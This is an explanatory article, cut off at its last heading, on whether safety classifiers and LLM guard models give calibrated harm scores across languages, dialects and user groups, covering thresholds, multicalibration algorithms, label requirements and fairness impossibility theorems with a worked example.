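# Whether safety classifiers stay calibrated across languages, dialects and user groups

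## How a safety classifier turns a message into a decision

A safety classifier is a model that scores text for harm so that a system can act on the score. Publishers and social platforms run these classifiers on comments, and AI chatbot companies run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. There is too much text for people to read it all, so the score alone usually determines whether a message goes through.

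Developers usually test a classifier on a large, mixed set of messages and report how it did overall. It can be right on average and still be wrong for particular groups, such as messages in Bengali or comments that mention Muslims. This can happen with an ordinary model and without bad luck, as a simple calculation with ten thousand messages shows.

### Toxicity classifiers and guard models

Toxicity classifiers, which score comments for abuse or hate, came first. The best known is Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably drive someone out of a discussion. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service shuts down after December 31, 2026, but much of the research on unequal errors used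 it.

Each website decides how to use the score. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes one approach, for the commenting software Talk. If a comment scores above the default threshold of 0.8, the commenter sees a warning and gets a chance to rewrite it. The rewritten comment appears as normal if it scores below the threshold. If it still scores above, it stays hidden and goes into a queue, where a moderator sees the score and accepts or rejects the comment.

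A guard model is a safety classifier, usually a language model itself, that checks the prompts sent to an AI system or the system's responses. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompt classification from response classification. In prompt classification, the guard model checks the user's message, and the system can reject it. In response classification, the guard model checks the chatbot's answer together with the prompt, and the system can withhold the answer. Checking the answer can still help after a user has found a jailbreak, a wording that bypasses the chatbot's safety training.

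A guard can also run while the chatbot is still writing. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) introduces ResponseGuard, which rereads the answer after every sentence and stops it once the probability of harm passes a set threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, it stopped 95% of harmful answers, typically 7% of the way through, but also 28.5% of harmless ones.

### Reading a probability off a language model

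A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Before each token it computes a raw score, called a logit, for everything in its vocabulary. Developers train a guard model to respond to a conversation with a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", which is a word and not yet a number. To get a number, Liu and colleagues take the logits of the two verdict tokens, ignore the rest of the vocabulary, and rescale the pair so that they sum to one:

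$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

Here *z* is the logit. The result depends only on the difference between the two logits. Equal logits give 0.5, an "unsafe" logit that is higher by 1 gives 0.73, and one that is higher by 5 gives 0.993. Other guards use the same formula with "harmful" and "unharmful", or "yes" and "no".

The rescaling discards how much probability the model gave to the two labels combined. If a model puts 3% of its probability on "unsafe", 1% on "safe" and 96% on other words, the formula still returns 0.75. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), which uses the one-letter labels U and S, keeps the full-vocabulary probabilities as a control.

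Some guards don't generate a verdict word. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) covers both designs. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard derive their verdicts from token probabilities, while Beaver uses a classification head, an extra output layer that produces a single number directly.

Neither design guarantees that the score matches any real frequency. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Reconstructed* that guards become overconfident because training puts all its weight on one verdict token, so a few telltale words in the text can decide the outcome. In an extreme case, Na found that 99.8% of the scores from a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict were zero or one.

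### The threshold and its two errors

Before a score can affect a message, someone must set a threshold, the score at which the system changes how it handles the message. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) offers administrators preset thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on the probability of "unsafe". At lower thresholds, the guard catches more borderline harm but also flags more harmless text.

A system can use more than one threshold. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for prompts in Bangla (Bengali), refuses a prompt when the probability that it is unsafe is at least 0.43. If that probability is lower but the most likely label has a probability of 0.55 or less, the guard sends the prompt to review. It allows all other prompts. Sending a message to a human reviewer instead of deciding automatically is called deferral. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the company's free moderation service,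 advises treating scores as signals for the application's own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions.

The system can make two kinds of mistake at any threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, and a high rate means over-blocking. The miss rate is the share of harmful messages that it fails to flag. The two rates have different denominators, and a reader can infer little about either from a single accuracy figure.

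*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 English items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Llama flagged a harmless sentence by someone who had found coming out to their parents hard but freeing. OLMo missed a statement, containing no slur, that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Hu does not break down the results by group or dialect, so the benchmark cannot show which people these errors affect most.

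Half of Hu's items are harmful by design, but on a real service the base rate, the share of messages that are harmful, is usually much lower. In Hu's cost calculation, OLMo becomes the best choice when 5% or less of the traffic is harmful, even though it misses many harmful messages, because there are so many harmless messages to flag by mistake. Mostly harmless traffic therefore calls for a low false positive rate, which is hard to achieve without losing recall (the share of harmful messages caught) when scores are stuck at zero and one. When Na allowed the reasoning guard a false positive rate of only 1%, it kept about a tenth of its recall, because almost no scores fell between the extremes, where a threshold could be set.

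### Calibration and ranking quality

A classifier is well calibrated if a fraction *p* of the messages it scores at *p* are harmful. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that 80% of the items a model scores at 0.8 should be positive. Without calibration, an operator who sets a threshold of 0.8 doesn't know how likely a message at that threshold is to be harmful.

"In fact harmful" is hard to define. Perspective's documentation, as a user quotes it on GitHub, describes the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic, but does not specify which reader.

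The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the messages into bins by score, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. In each bin, take the distance between the average score and the share of messages that are harmful. Then average those distances, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,h_m - s_m\,\bigr|$$

The *N* messages are divided into *M* bins. Bin *m* holds *n<sub>m</sub>* messages with an average score of *s<sub>m</sub>*, and a fraction *h<sub>m</sub>* of them are harmful. A calibration error of zero means perfect calibration, but with few messages per bin, even a perfectly calibrated classifier will show some error by chance.

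Much of the guard-model literature, including work by Liu and colleagues, uses a variant of ECE that compares the model's confidence in its own verdict with how often the verdict is correct. A score of 0.1 then counts as 90% confidence in "safe" and lands in the same bin as a score of 0.9. As a result, the variant can fail to detect scores that are too low in some language. Suppose a classifier gives half its messages 0.9 and half 0.1, and all of the 0.9 messages and 20% of the 0.1 messages are harmful. Both scores understate the rate of harm by ten points, so ECE by the formula above is 0.1. But the verdicts are correct for 100% of the first half and 80% of the second. The average is 90%, which matches the stated confidence, so the variant gives an error of zero.

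Ranking quality is separate from calibration. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that a random harmful message scores above a random harmless one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, halving every score leaves it unchanged but makes calibrated scores too low. Lek and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard was the best of the guards they compared at ranking unsafe examples, but its probabilities were less reliable than those of their own model. Hu rescaled each general-purpose model's logits by one fitted number, which cut the model's calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decisions or the order of the items by confidence.

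OpenAI announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that the new model's scores more accurately represent the probability of a policy violation. It also reported progress in 40 languages, but the measure it charted by language was AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which like AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A higher AUPRC in Khmer therefore does not establish that a score of 0.8 in Khmer means an 80% probability of a violation. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) also gives AUPRC, for 13 categories of harm (from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content), but no calibration figures.

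### A worked example with two groups

A group here is any set of messages or users that one can pick out. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 messages, 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B, and its classifier scores each message either 0.8 or 0.2. The threshold is 0.5, so the system flags every message scored 0.8. The base rates are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Group A | Group B | Both together |
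|---|---|---|---|
| Messages scored 0.8 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmful among them | 738 (82%) | 62 (62%) | 800 (80%) |
| Messages scored 0.2 | 8,100 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Harmful among them | 1,440 (18%) | 360 (40%) | 1,800 (20%) |
| Base rate | 24% | 42% | 26% |
| False positive rate | 2.4% | 6.6% | 2.7% |
| Miss rate | 66% | 85% | 69% |
| ECE | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0 |

Across all messages, the classifier is perfectly calibrated: 80% of those scored 0.8 are harmful, as are 20% of those scored 0.2. In group B, however, the figures are 62% and 40%. Group B supplies only a tenth of the messages at each score, so an error of about two points in the opposite direction in group A cancels B's error of about twenty points.

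In group B, the system flags 38 of the 578 harmless messages (6.6%) and lets through 360 of the 422 harmful ones (85%). B has both too much blocking and too little protection because its high scores are too high and its low scores are too low. The scores also rank messages less accurately in B. With ties counted as half, the AUC is 0.66 in A and 0.54 in B, slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

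The damage depends on how the operator uses the score. Suppose the platform's rule is that a person should review any message with more than a 30% chance of being harmful, so the operator sets the review threshold at 0.3. The 900 messages from B that score 0.2 then go unreviewed, although 40% of them are harmful. The rule fails in B even though the operator followed it and checked the calibration.

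### Language, subject and author

Studies define group B differently. Some group messages by the language or dialect of the text, some by the people the text mentions, and some by the person who wrote it. These groupings are easy to confuse. *DriftGuard* (2026), for instance, states in a single sentence that classifiers over-predict toxicity for "dialectal or identity-associated language" and that marginalized groups bear the errors. Posts in African American English (the variety of English spoken in many Black communities in the United States), comments about Black people, and posts by Black authors overlap, but a Black author's post about gardening in standard English belongs only to the last category, and anyone can write a comment about Black people.

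Messages are easiest to group by language, since software can usually detect it from the message itself. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a system that moderates TikTok clips, groups 790 test clips by source language, Vietnamese or English. Software could not confidently detect the language of 74 clips, and the audit keeps these as a separate group because dropping them could hide a disparity. It does not guess anyone's demographics, because such guesses introduce their own biases.

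Grouping comments by subject requires someone to label which people each comment mentions. Civil Comments, a widely used dataset of online comments, includes these labels. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) uses 447,998 of its comments and 13 overlapping groups based on mentions of gender, LGBTQ identity, religion and race. The labels don't identify who wrote a comment, so they can be used to test whether a classifier over-flags comments that mention Muslims, but not whether it over-flags comments written by Muslims.

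Authorship is the hardest, because the text often doesn't reveal it and it can change the right answer. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied slurs that some members of the targeted communities have reclaimed. They asked 21 annotators from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities whether they would report texts containing these slurs as hate speech if the author belonged to the community, and if the author did not. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores fitted the answers for an outside author better. A classifier that receives only the text gives the same words the same score whoever wrote them, so it cannot match both sets of answers where they differ. Agreement among the annotators was also low, ranging from 0.06 to 0.21 depending on the slur, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The sample is small, and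 Chance and colleagues don't claim that the results generalize, but they suggest that for some messages there may be no single harm rate for a score to match, even within one community.

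## Multicalibration: requiring accurate scores in every group

In the worked example, the classifier was calibrated over all 10,000 messages but about twenty points off in group B. Requiring calibration in A and B separately helps, but errors can still average out within B. Suppose B consists of comments that mention Muslims, half plainly harmless and half abusive. A classifier that scores every comment in B at 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on B, although it gives a harmless remark about Ramadan the same score as an insult.

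Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) used this kind of case in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* to argue that calibration over a few large groups is too coarse. But nobody can learn the right probability for every message from a limited number of labels. As a compromise, they proposed multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated in every one of a large collection of groups. The groups may overlap, and they need not match any legally protected category. Each one only has to be reasonably large and easy to recognize from the available data, for instance by a small decision tree or a combination of four attributes, such as "in Bengali, under ten words, a reply, mentions a religion". The paper's examples are loans and medical tests, but the mathematics is the same for messages.

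### The definition

The literature has several versions of the definition. Tax and colleagues use one that covers most of them. A classifier *f* is multicalibrated with tolerance α if, for every group *h* in the collection and every score interval *g*,

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,h(X)\;g(f(X))\;(Y-f(X))\,]\,\bigr| \;\le\; \alpha\,\tau_h$$

*X* is a message and anything else the system knows about it. *f(X)* is its score, and *Y* is 1 if its label is "harmful" and 0 if not. *Y − f(X)* is the residual, the amount by which the score was too low. *h(X)* is 1 for messages in the group and 0 for all others, and *g(f(X))* is 1 when the score falls in the interval and 0 when it doesn't. A group and an interval together define a cell, such as the messages in B that score about 0.8. Multiplying the residual by *h(X)* and *g(f(X))* makes it zero outside the cell, and 𝔼 takes the average over all messages.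 Residuals of opposite sign should cancel within a cell because calibration only concerns averages.

The remaining symbol, τ<sub>h</sub>, is a scale that can differ from group to group. It largely determines whether the definition protects minorities.

### Small groups and the choice of scale

The simplest choice is τ<sub>h</sub> = 1, the same bound for every group. Because the average runs over all messages, each cell's error then counts in proportion to the cell's share of the traffic. In the worked example this gives:

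| Cell | Share of all messages | Harm rate minus score | Share × difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, scored 0.8 | 9% | +0.02 | +0.0018 |
| A, scored 0.2 | 81% | −0.022 | −0.018 |
| B, scored 0.8 | 1% | −0.18 | −0.0018 |
| B, scored 0.2 | 9% | +0.20 | +0.018 |

After weighting, B's 18-point error at a score of 0.8 is only 0.0018, so with a tolerance of 0.02 the classifier passes the test without any correction. The weighted errors of A and B cancel, which means they are the same size, so a uniform bound cannot identify B as the group with the problem.

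A bound conditional on the group avoids this. *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (Shabat, Cohen and Mansour, 2020) compares the average score with the harm rate inside each cell and doesn't multiply the difference by the cell's share. B's errors then count as 0.18 and 0.20. Some cells have to be exempt, because three messages are too few to estimate a harm rate. The paper tests only groups that make up at least a share γ of all messages, and only intervals that hold at least a share ψ of the group.

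The original definition from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues is also conditional on the group, but it has a different exemption, which lets a fraction α of each group go unchecked. With α = 0.1, that fraction could be all 100 of B's messages scored 0.8, which are the ones the system flags. An operator who adopts a conditional definition still has to check that the exemption doesn't cover the high scores.

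Tax and colleagues use an intermediate scale. They set τ<sub>h</sub>² to the average of *h(X) f(X)(1 − f(X))*, so τ<sub>h</sub> grows roughly with the square root of the group's share. In the example, τ<sub>h</sub> is 0.38 for A and 0.13 for B, so the same weighted error counts about three times as much in B. The result measures the strength of the statistical evidence of miscalibration. This is useful for an alarm, but a large group with a trivial error can still look worse than a small group with a serious one.

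### The algorithm, and why it stops

The procedure of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues is simple enough to run by hand:

1. Start with some scores. The original gives every message 0.5, but the scores of a finished classifier will do.
2. Cut the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, and go through every cell that is large enough.
3. In each cell, compare the average score with the harm rate among labelled messages. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to every score in the cell, and cut off the results at 0 and 1.
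4. Go through the cells again until a full pass changes nothing. Then replace the scores in each interval by their average.

A common variant corrects the worst cell first. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of its baselines. On the two-group example with a tolerance of 0.01, this variant first raises B's low scores from 0.2 to 0.40, then lowers B's high scores from 0.8 to 0.62. It then makes two small corrections in A, from 0.2 to about 0.18 and from 0.8 to 0.82. The next pass makes no corrections.

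The platform's 30% review rule now works, because B's 900 messages scored at 0.40 are above that threshold. Flagging at 0.5 doesn't change, because no score has crossed 0.5.

Four corrections were enough because A and B don't overlap. If they did, shifting B's scores would also shift some of A's and might make a previously correct cell wrong. A shifted message also moves to a new interval, where it is grouped with different messages. So it isn't obvious that the process ever ends.

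The proof that it does uses the squared error, the sum of (true probability − score)² over all messages. Take a cell with *n* messages whose scores are too low by *r* on average. Adding *r* to each of them changes the squared error by

$$\sum (p_i - s_i)^2 - \sum (p_i - s_i - r)^2 \;=\; 2r\sum (p_i - s_i) - n r^2 \;=\; n r^2$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the true probability for message *i* and *s<sub>i</sub>* its score. Every correction thus removes *nr²*, and since the algorithm only touches cells above a minimum size with a gap above a minimum size, it always removes at least some fixed amount. The squared error cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must run out. In the example they remove 36, 3.2, 4.0 and 0.4, which takes the squared error measured against the labels from 1,600 to about 1,556.

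With estimated harm rates in place of exact ones, and intervals as wide as the tolerance, the bound is on the order of 1/(α⁴γ) corrections, regardless of the number of groups. Running time does grow with the number of groups, because each pass visits every group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that under standard cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm can avoid some growth of this kind for arbitrary collections of groups. Practical versions, such as Tax and colleagues' MCGrad, search for bad cells with a regression or a decision tree instead of checking them one by one.

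The squared-error argument also suggests that multicalibration reduces accuracy only slightly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor exists whose average squared error is within 6α of the best in any chosen set of predictors. In simulations with finite data, however, Ye and Li (2026, *Multicalibration Boosting*) found that using more groups and finer intervals improved calibration but slightly raised the overall error, particularly when the cells became small. Stopping early limited this increase, and choosing the stopping point by cross-validation (testing on held-out parts of the data) worked reliably. In the same simulations, a random forest was often more accurate overall than a linear model but more biased in some groups, so each group needs checking even when average accuracy is good.

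### How many labels it takes

Each correction changes which messages share an interval, so each check the algorithm makes depends on the results of earlier ones. If it keeps reusing the same labels, it starts to fit chance patterns in them. Using fresh labels for every correction would prevent this but would require many more labels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead put a filter between the algorithm and the labels, a technique from differential privacy (a field that limits what an analysis can reveal about any one record). The algorithm submits its guess for a cell, and the filter confirms the guess if it is close or returns a noisy estimate if it is not.

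The number of labels needed depends heavily on how multicalibration is defined. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) settles the question for errors weighted by group share. It computes an ECE for each group, weighting each cell by its share of all messages, and takes the worst group's value. Plain calibration needs on the order of 1/ε² labels for an error of ε, because giving every message the overall harm rate as its score is enough to be calibrated. Multicalibration needs about 1/ε³ once the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks. The proof constructs groups that force a learner to recover the harm rate in fine detail.

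The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so its numbers are useful only for comparison. The last column assumes an error of 0.05, groups that each make up at least a tenth of the traffic, and intervals that each contain at least a tenth of a group.

| Requirement | Labels, in order of magnitude | With the assumed values |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration without groups | 1/ε² | 400 |
| Share-weighted, *k* fixed groups | at most 2<sup>k</sup>/ε² | 3.3 million for *k* = 13 |
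| Share-weighted, many groups | 1/ε³ | 8,000 |
| Conditional on the group, to measure the error | 1/(ε²γψ) | 40,000 |
| Conditional on the group, to learn the scores by the original algorithm | at most 1/(ε<sup>5.5</sup>γ<sup>1.5</sup>) | 450 million |

The bound for fixed groups comes from splitting the messages by every possible combination of group memberships. This is practical for two or three groups but impractical for thirteen, the number of identity groups in the Civil Comments study. With that many groups, the 1/ε³ method is far better.

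The 8,000 figure guarantees little for small groups, because a share-weighted error of 0.05 allows an average error of 0.5 inside a group that supplies a tenth of the messages. To hold the average error within such a group to 0.05, the operator has to set ε to 0.005, which raises 1/ε³ to 8 million. Estimating a harm rate to within about five points takes some 400 messages, and if only one message in a hundred falls in the cell, a random sample must be a hundred times larger, which explains the figure of 40,000 from Shabat and colleagues. They also prove that no method can work with substantially fewer. The original theory's 450 million is a worst-case guarantee, not an estimate of what an operator needs, but it far exceeds the amount of labelled text that exists in most languages.

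Until mid-2026, the methods that achieved the 1/ε³ rate drew each score partly at random. In a safety classifier, this would let abusers resubmit a blocked message until it passed. Fixing the random draws in advance would prevent this, but it can make the scores miscalibrated. Suppose a service receives only two messages, equally often, one always harmless and the other always harmful. A classifier that gives the harmless one a score of 1/3 two times in three and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the harmful one, is perfectly calibrated. If the draws are fixed so that each message always gets the same one of these scores, the calibration error is at least 1/6. In *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, Noarov and Roth (2026) reached the 1/ε³ rate with fixed scores, whereas earlier deterministic methods needed about 1/ε⁶. The more often a message has appeared in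 the data, the narrower the range of scores their method permits for it.

### Multiaccuracy

A cheaper requirement drops the score intervals. A classifier is multiaccurate if its average score in each group matches the group's harm rate:

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,h(X)\,(Y-f(X))\,]\,\bigr| \le \alpha$$

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multiaccuracy as a step towards multicalibration, under the name "accurate in expectation". *Multiaccuracy* (2018) turns it into a method for auditing and repairing a finished classifier whose inner workings are hidden, using a fairly small set of labelled examples. The groups stay the same as the scores are adjusted, so reusing labels is largely no longer a problem. About 1/(ε²γ) labels are enough to bound the error within each group, or 4,000 under the table's assumptions. Jin and colleagues note that a single linear model can achieve multiaccuracy,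 but call it a far weaker notion than multicalibration.

The worked example shows how much weaker multiaccuracy is than multicalibration. B's average score is 0.26 and its harm rate is 0.42, so the simplest multiaccurate repair adds 0.16 to every score in B. The low scores rise from 0.2 to 0.36, close to the true rate of 0.40. But the high scores rise from 0.8 to 0.96, although only 62% of those messages are harmful. Harmless messages in B that already scored high now look almost certainly harmful. Multiaccuracy works when a group's scores are all too high or all too low. When the classifier is overconfident in both directions, as in B, the repair can make the high scores less accurate.

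*Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) defines requirements between multiaccuracy and full multicalibration, using simple polynomials of the score instead of intervals. The upper bound on the number of labels required can be more than 200 times smaller than for full multicalibration, even at a loose tolerance of 0.25.

### One score for many costs

Different services want different things from the same score. A children's game may prefer to block too much, and a forum for survivors of abuse may prefer to block too little. If the score were the true probability of harm, each service could work out its own threshold. Blocking is worthwhile when the score exceeds

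$$\frac{c_{\text{block}}}{c_{\text{block}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

where *c*<sub>block</sub> is the cost of blocking a harmless message and *c*<sub>miss</sub> the cost of letting a harmful one through. The same formula applies to review. The threshold of 0.3 in the example is right if a needless review costs 3 and a missed harmful message costs 7. With the uncorrected scores, B's 900 low-scored messages go unread, at a cost of 360 × 7 = 2,520. With the corrected scores a person reads them, and the 540 harmless ones cost 1,620.

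Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, showed that multicalibrated scores can stand in for true probabilities in this way, even when they are far from the true probability for individual messages. An omnipredictor is a classifier whose scores, after a simple conversion that depends only on the costs, lead to decisions nearly as good as those of the best rule in a comparison class:

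$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(k_\ell(f(X)),Y)\,] \;\le\; \min_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(c(X),Y)\,] + \varepsilon$$

Here ℓ is the loss (the penalty for an action given the true label), *k*<sub>ℓ</sub> converts scores to actions, and *c* is a rule from the class 𝒞. The developer trains once, without knowing ℓ. Recalibrating a single classifier in the ordinary way doesn't achieve this. Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which the best linear rule weights the two input features differently as the loss changes, and relabelling the scores of the best rule for one loss cannot recover the best rule for another.

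The guarantee requires the classifier to be multicalibrated for the comparison class itself, which here can contain real-valued functions as well as groups. It also requires losses that are convex and do not change too abruptly. The comparison extends to weighted sums of the functions in the class but not to cut-offs applied to those sums, for which Gopalan and colleagues give counterexamples. This exclusion matters in moderation, where the natural alternative is often a rule of the form "block if this weighted sum exceeds a limit".

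Later work covers more kinds of loss and needs fewer labels. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a stronger theorem, in which calibration plus multiaccuracy is enough even for losses that aren't convex. This doesn't contradict the counterexamples, because the multiaccuracy has to hold for functions built from the losses and the comparison rules together. According to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025), a 2023 method needed on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ labels. Noarov and Roth need about 1/ε², with a factor for the complexity of the class, which is fewer than multicalibration itself needs.

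An operator who only wants good decisions in total could therefore use a weaker condition than multicalibration. But the total is an average over all messages, and B contributes only a tenth of it, so decisions for B could be poor even when the total is good. Gopalan and colleagues show that the guarantee also holds within each group if the classifier is multicalibrated for every combination of a group and a comparison rule. *Panprediction* (2025) studies this stronger goal of handling many losses and many groups at once.

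### When the mix of users changes

Calibration over all messages also depends on each group's share of the traffic. Suppose group B grows from a tenth of the traffic to half, while the model and each group's behaviour stay the same. Of the messages that the uncorrected classifier scores at 0.8, 72% are now harmful instead of 80%, and of those it scores at 0.2, 29% are harmful. The corrected scores stay calibrated because they were calibrated within each group. Their average also matches the new overall harm rate of 33%, while the average of the uncorrected scores stays at 26%.

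Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) formalised this as a theorem in *Universal adaptability*. The usual way to estimate an average in a new population is to reweight the old labelled data to resemble that population, which requires a new model for every target. Their method instead averages the scores of one multicalibrated predictor over unlabelled data from the target. Its error is at most the reweighting method's error, plus α and a penalty for how badly the chosen class describes the shift. Multiaccuracy is enough for this result.

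The theorem assumes that the relation between message and label stays the same and that the class can express the shift. If B grew only by gaining speakers of one dialect, and the collection had no group for that dialect, the theorem would guarantee little. The guarantee concerns the average harm rate in the new population, not the score of any particular message. Ye and Li extend it to cover when multicalibration itself carries over to a nearby population, which again depends on how well the class represents the shift.

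Kim and colleagues tested the method on health surveys. They used data from one US survey, where 15-year mortality was 27.7%, to predict mortality in another, where it was 17.6%. An ordinary random forest missed the overall rate by 1.1 points, and the multicalibrated version missed it by 0.5. The correction also helped in most subgroups. For people aged 18 to 24, the error fell from 6.0 points to 1.8, though the true rate was only 2.2%. For people over 75, the error rose from 0.5 points to 2.2. A second experiment, on voting, showed that the choice of class matters in practice as well as in the theorem. A predictor corrected with decision trees did well when the shift followed a decision tree and badly when it followed a logistic curve.

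None of this helps when the meaning of messages changes. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that if the relation between input and label differs between populations, no single predictor is best in all of them. This relation changes when a harmless phrase becomes a slur or when the moderation policy changes, and both cases call for new labels.

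### Groups, labels and ranking

Multicalibration protects only the groups that the class can express. If the only input is text, the class cannot include "posts by Black authors", so scores for those posts as a whole can be badly wrong even when every group defined by wording passes the test. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an extreme example in which the data's only attribute is membership in a disadvantaged group, so no method can find the members for whom the group's average score is wrong.

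Multicalibration also guarantees accuracy only relative to the labels. In the definition, *Y* is whatever the annotators decided, so if they marked harmless posts in some dialect as abusive, a perfectly multicalibrated classifier will reproduce their error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call unfair data the most important thing their theory leaves out.

Finally, a calibrated score may rank messages badly. A classifier that scores every message at its group's harm rate, 0.24 in A and 0.42 in B, is multicalibrated for the two groups but no better than guessing within each. The corrected scores in the worked example rank messages better than that, but the AUC within B is still 0.54 because the correction left the order of B's scores unchanged. The AUC over all messages rises from 0.64 to 0.68 because B's messages at 0.40 now rank above A's at 0.18. To separate harmful from harmless messages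 within B, the platform would need to add groups to the collection that divide B along those lines, or use a classifier that distinguishes them more accurately.

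## Why calibrated scores can still give groups unequal error rates

Correcting the scores in the two-group example made them accurate in both groups but widened the gap in error rates. At the review threshold of 0.3, the uncorrected classifier sent 2.4% of group A's harmless messages and 6.6% of group B's to a reviewer. After the correction, every message from B scored at least 0.40, so all 578 of B's harmless messages went to review, while A's rate stayed at 2.4%.

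Part of the gap arises because the classifier separates harmful from harmless messages poorly in B. But B also has a higher base rate, and proofs from 2016 and 2017 show that different base rates create this kind of conflict between calibration and equal error rates for any imperfect classifier.

### COMPAS and the impossibility theorem

The proofs grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct, and in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) traced the conflict to different base rates. In the data from Broward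 County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three fairness conditions. In moderation, they would require that scores be calibrated within each group, that harmless messages have the same average score in both groups, and that harmful messages also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the classifier predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and all three can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a later proof that equal error rates also conflict with a weaker form of calibration.

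The theorem has a short proof, which Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, present geometrically. Take *n* messages from one group that a calibrated classifier scores at *s*. Of these, *n*(1 − *s*) are harmless, and their scores add up to *ns*(1 − *s*). The other *ns* are harmful, and each falls short of a perfect score of 1 by 1 − *s*, so the total shortfall is also *ns*(1 − *s*). The two totals match at every score, so they match for the whole group. If harmless messages score *a* on average, harmful ones fall short of 1 by *b* on average, and the base rate is *p*, then

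$$(1-p)\,a = p\,b$$

If *a* and *b* are the same in both groups, *p* must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect and *a* and *b* are both zero. In the corrected example, harmless messages score 0.19 on average in A and 0.41 in B. Harmful messages in A average 0.40, slightly lower than harmless messages in B.

### From scores to flags

Users experience a classifier's flags rather than its average scores. Chouldechova's result concerns these flags and uses the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged messages that are harmful.

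Among *N* messages with base rate *p*, the system catches *pN*(1 − miss rate) harmful ones. For each harmful message it flags, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV harmless ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false flags, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* harmless messages gives the false positive rate:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{miss rate})$$

If two groups have the same PPV and miss rate, the group with the higher base rate has the higher false positive rate. The table uses 10,000 messages per group, a PPV of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2.

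| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmful and flagged | 160 | 800 |
| Harmless messages | 9,800 | 9,000 |
| Harmless and flagged | 40 | 200 |
| False positive rate | 0.4% | 2.2% |

Suppose the second group consists of comments that mention a religious minority, and its base rate is higher because strangers abuse that minority. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the system catches the same share of abuse in each. Yet it flags harmless comments about the minority more than five times as often as harmless comments in the other group. Members of the minority probably write many of those harmless comments, so the people who receive the most abuse also run the greatest risk of having their comments wrongly blocked.

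Lowering their false positive rate to 0.4% at the same PPV would mean missing 85% of the abuse. Reaching 0.4% while keeping the miss rate at 20% would require a considerably better classifier, with a PPV of 96% and 37 false flags instead of 200.

### What can still be combined

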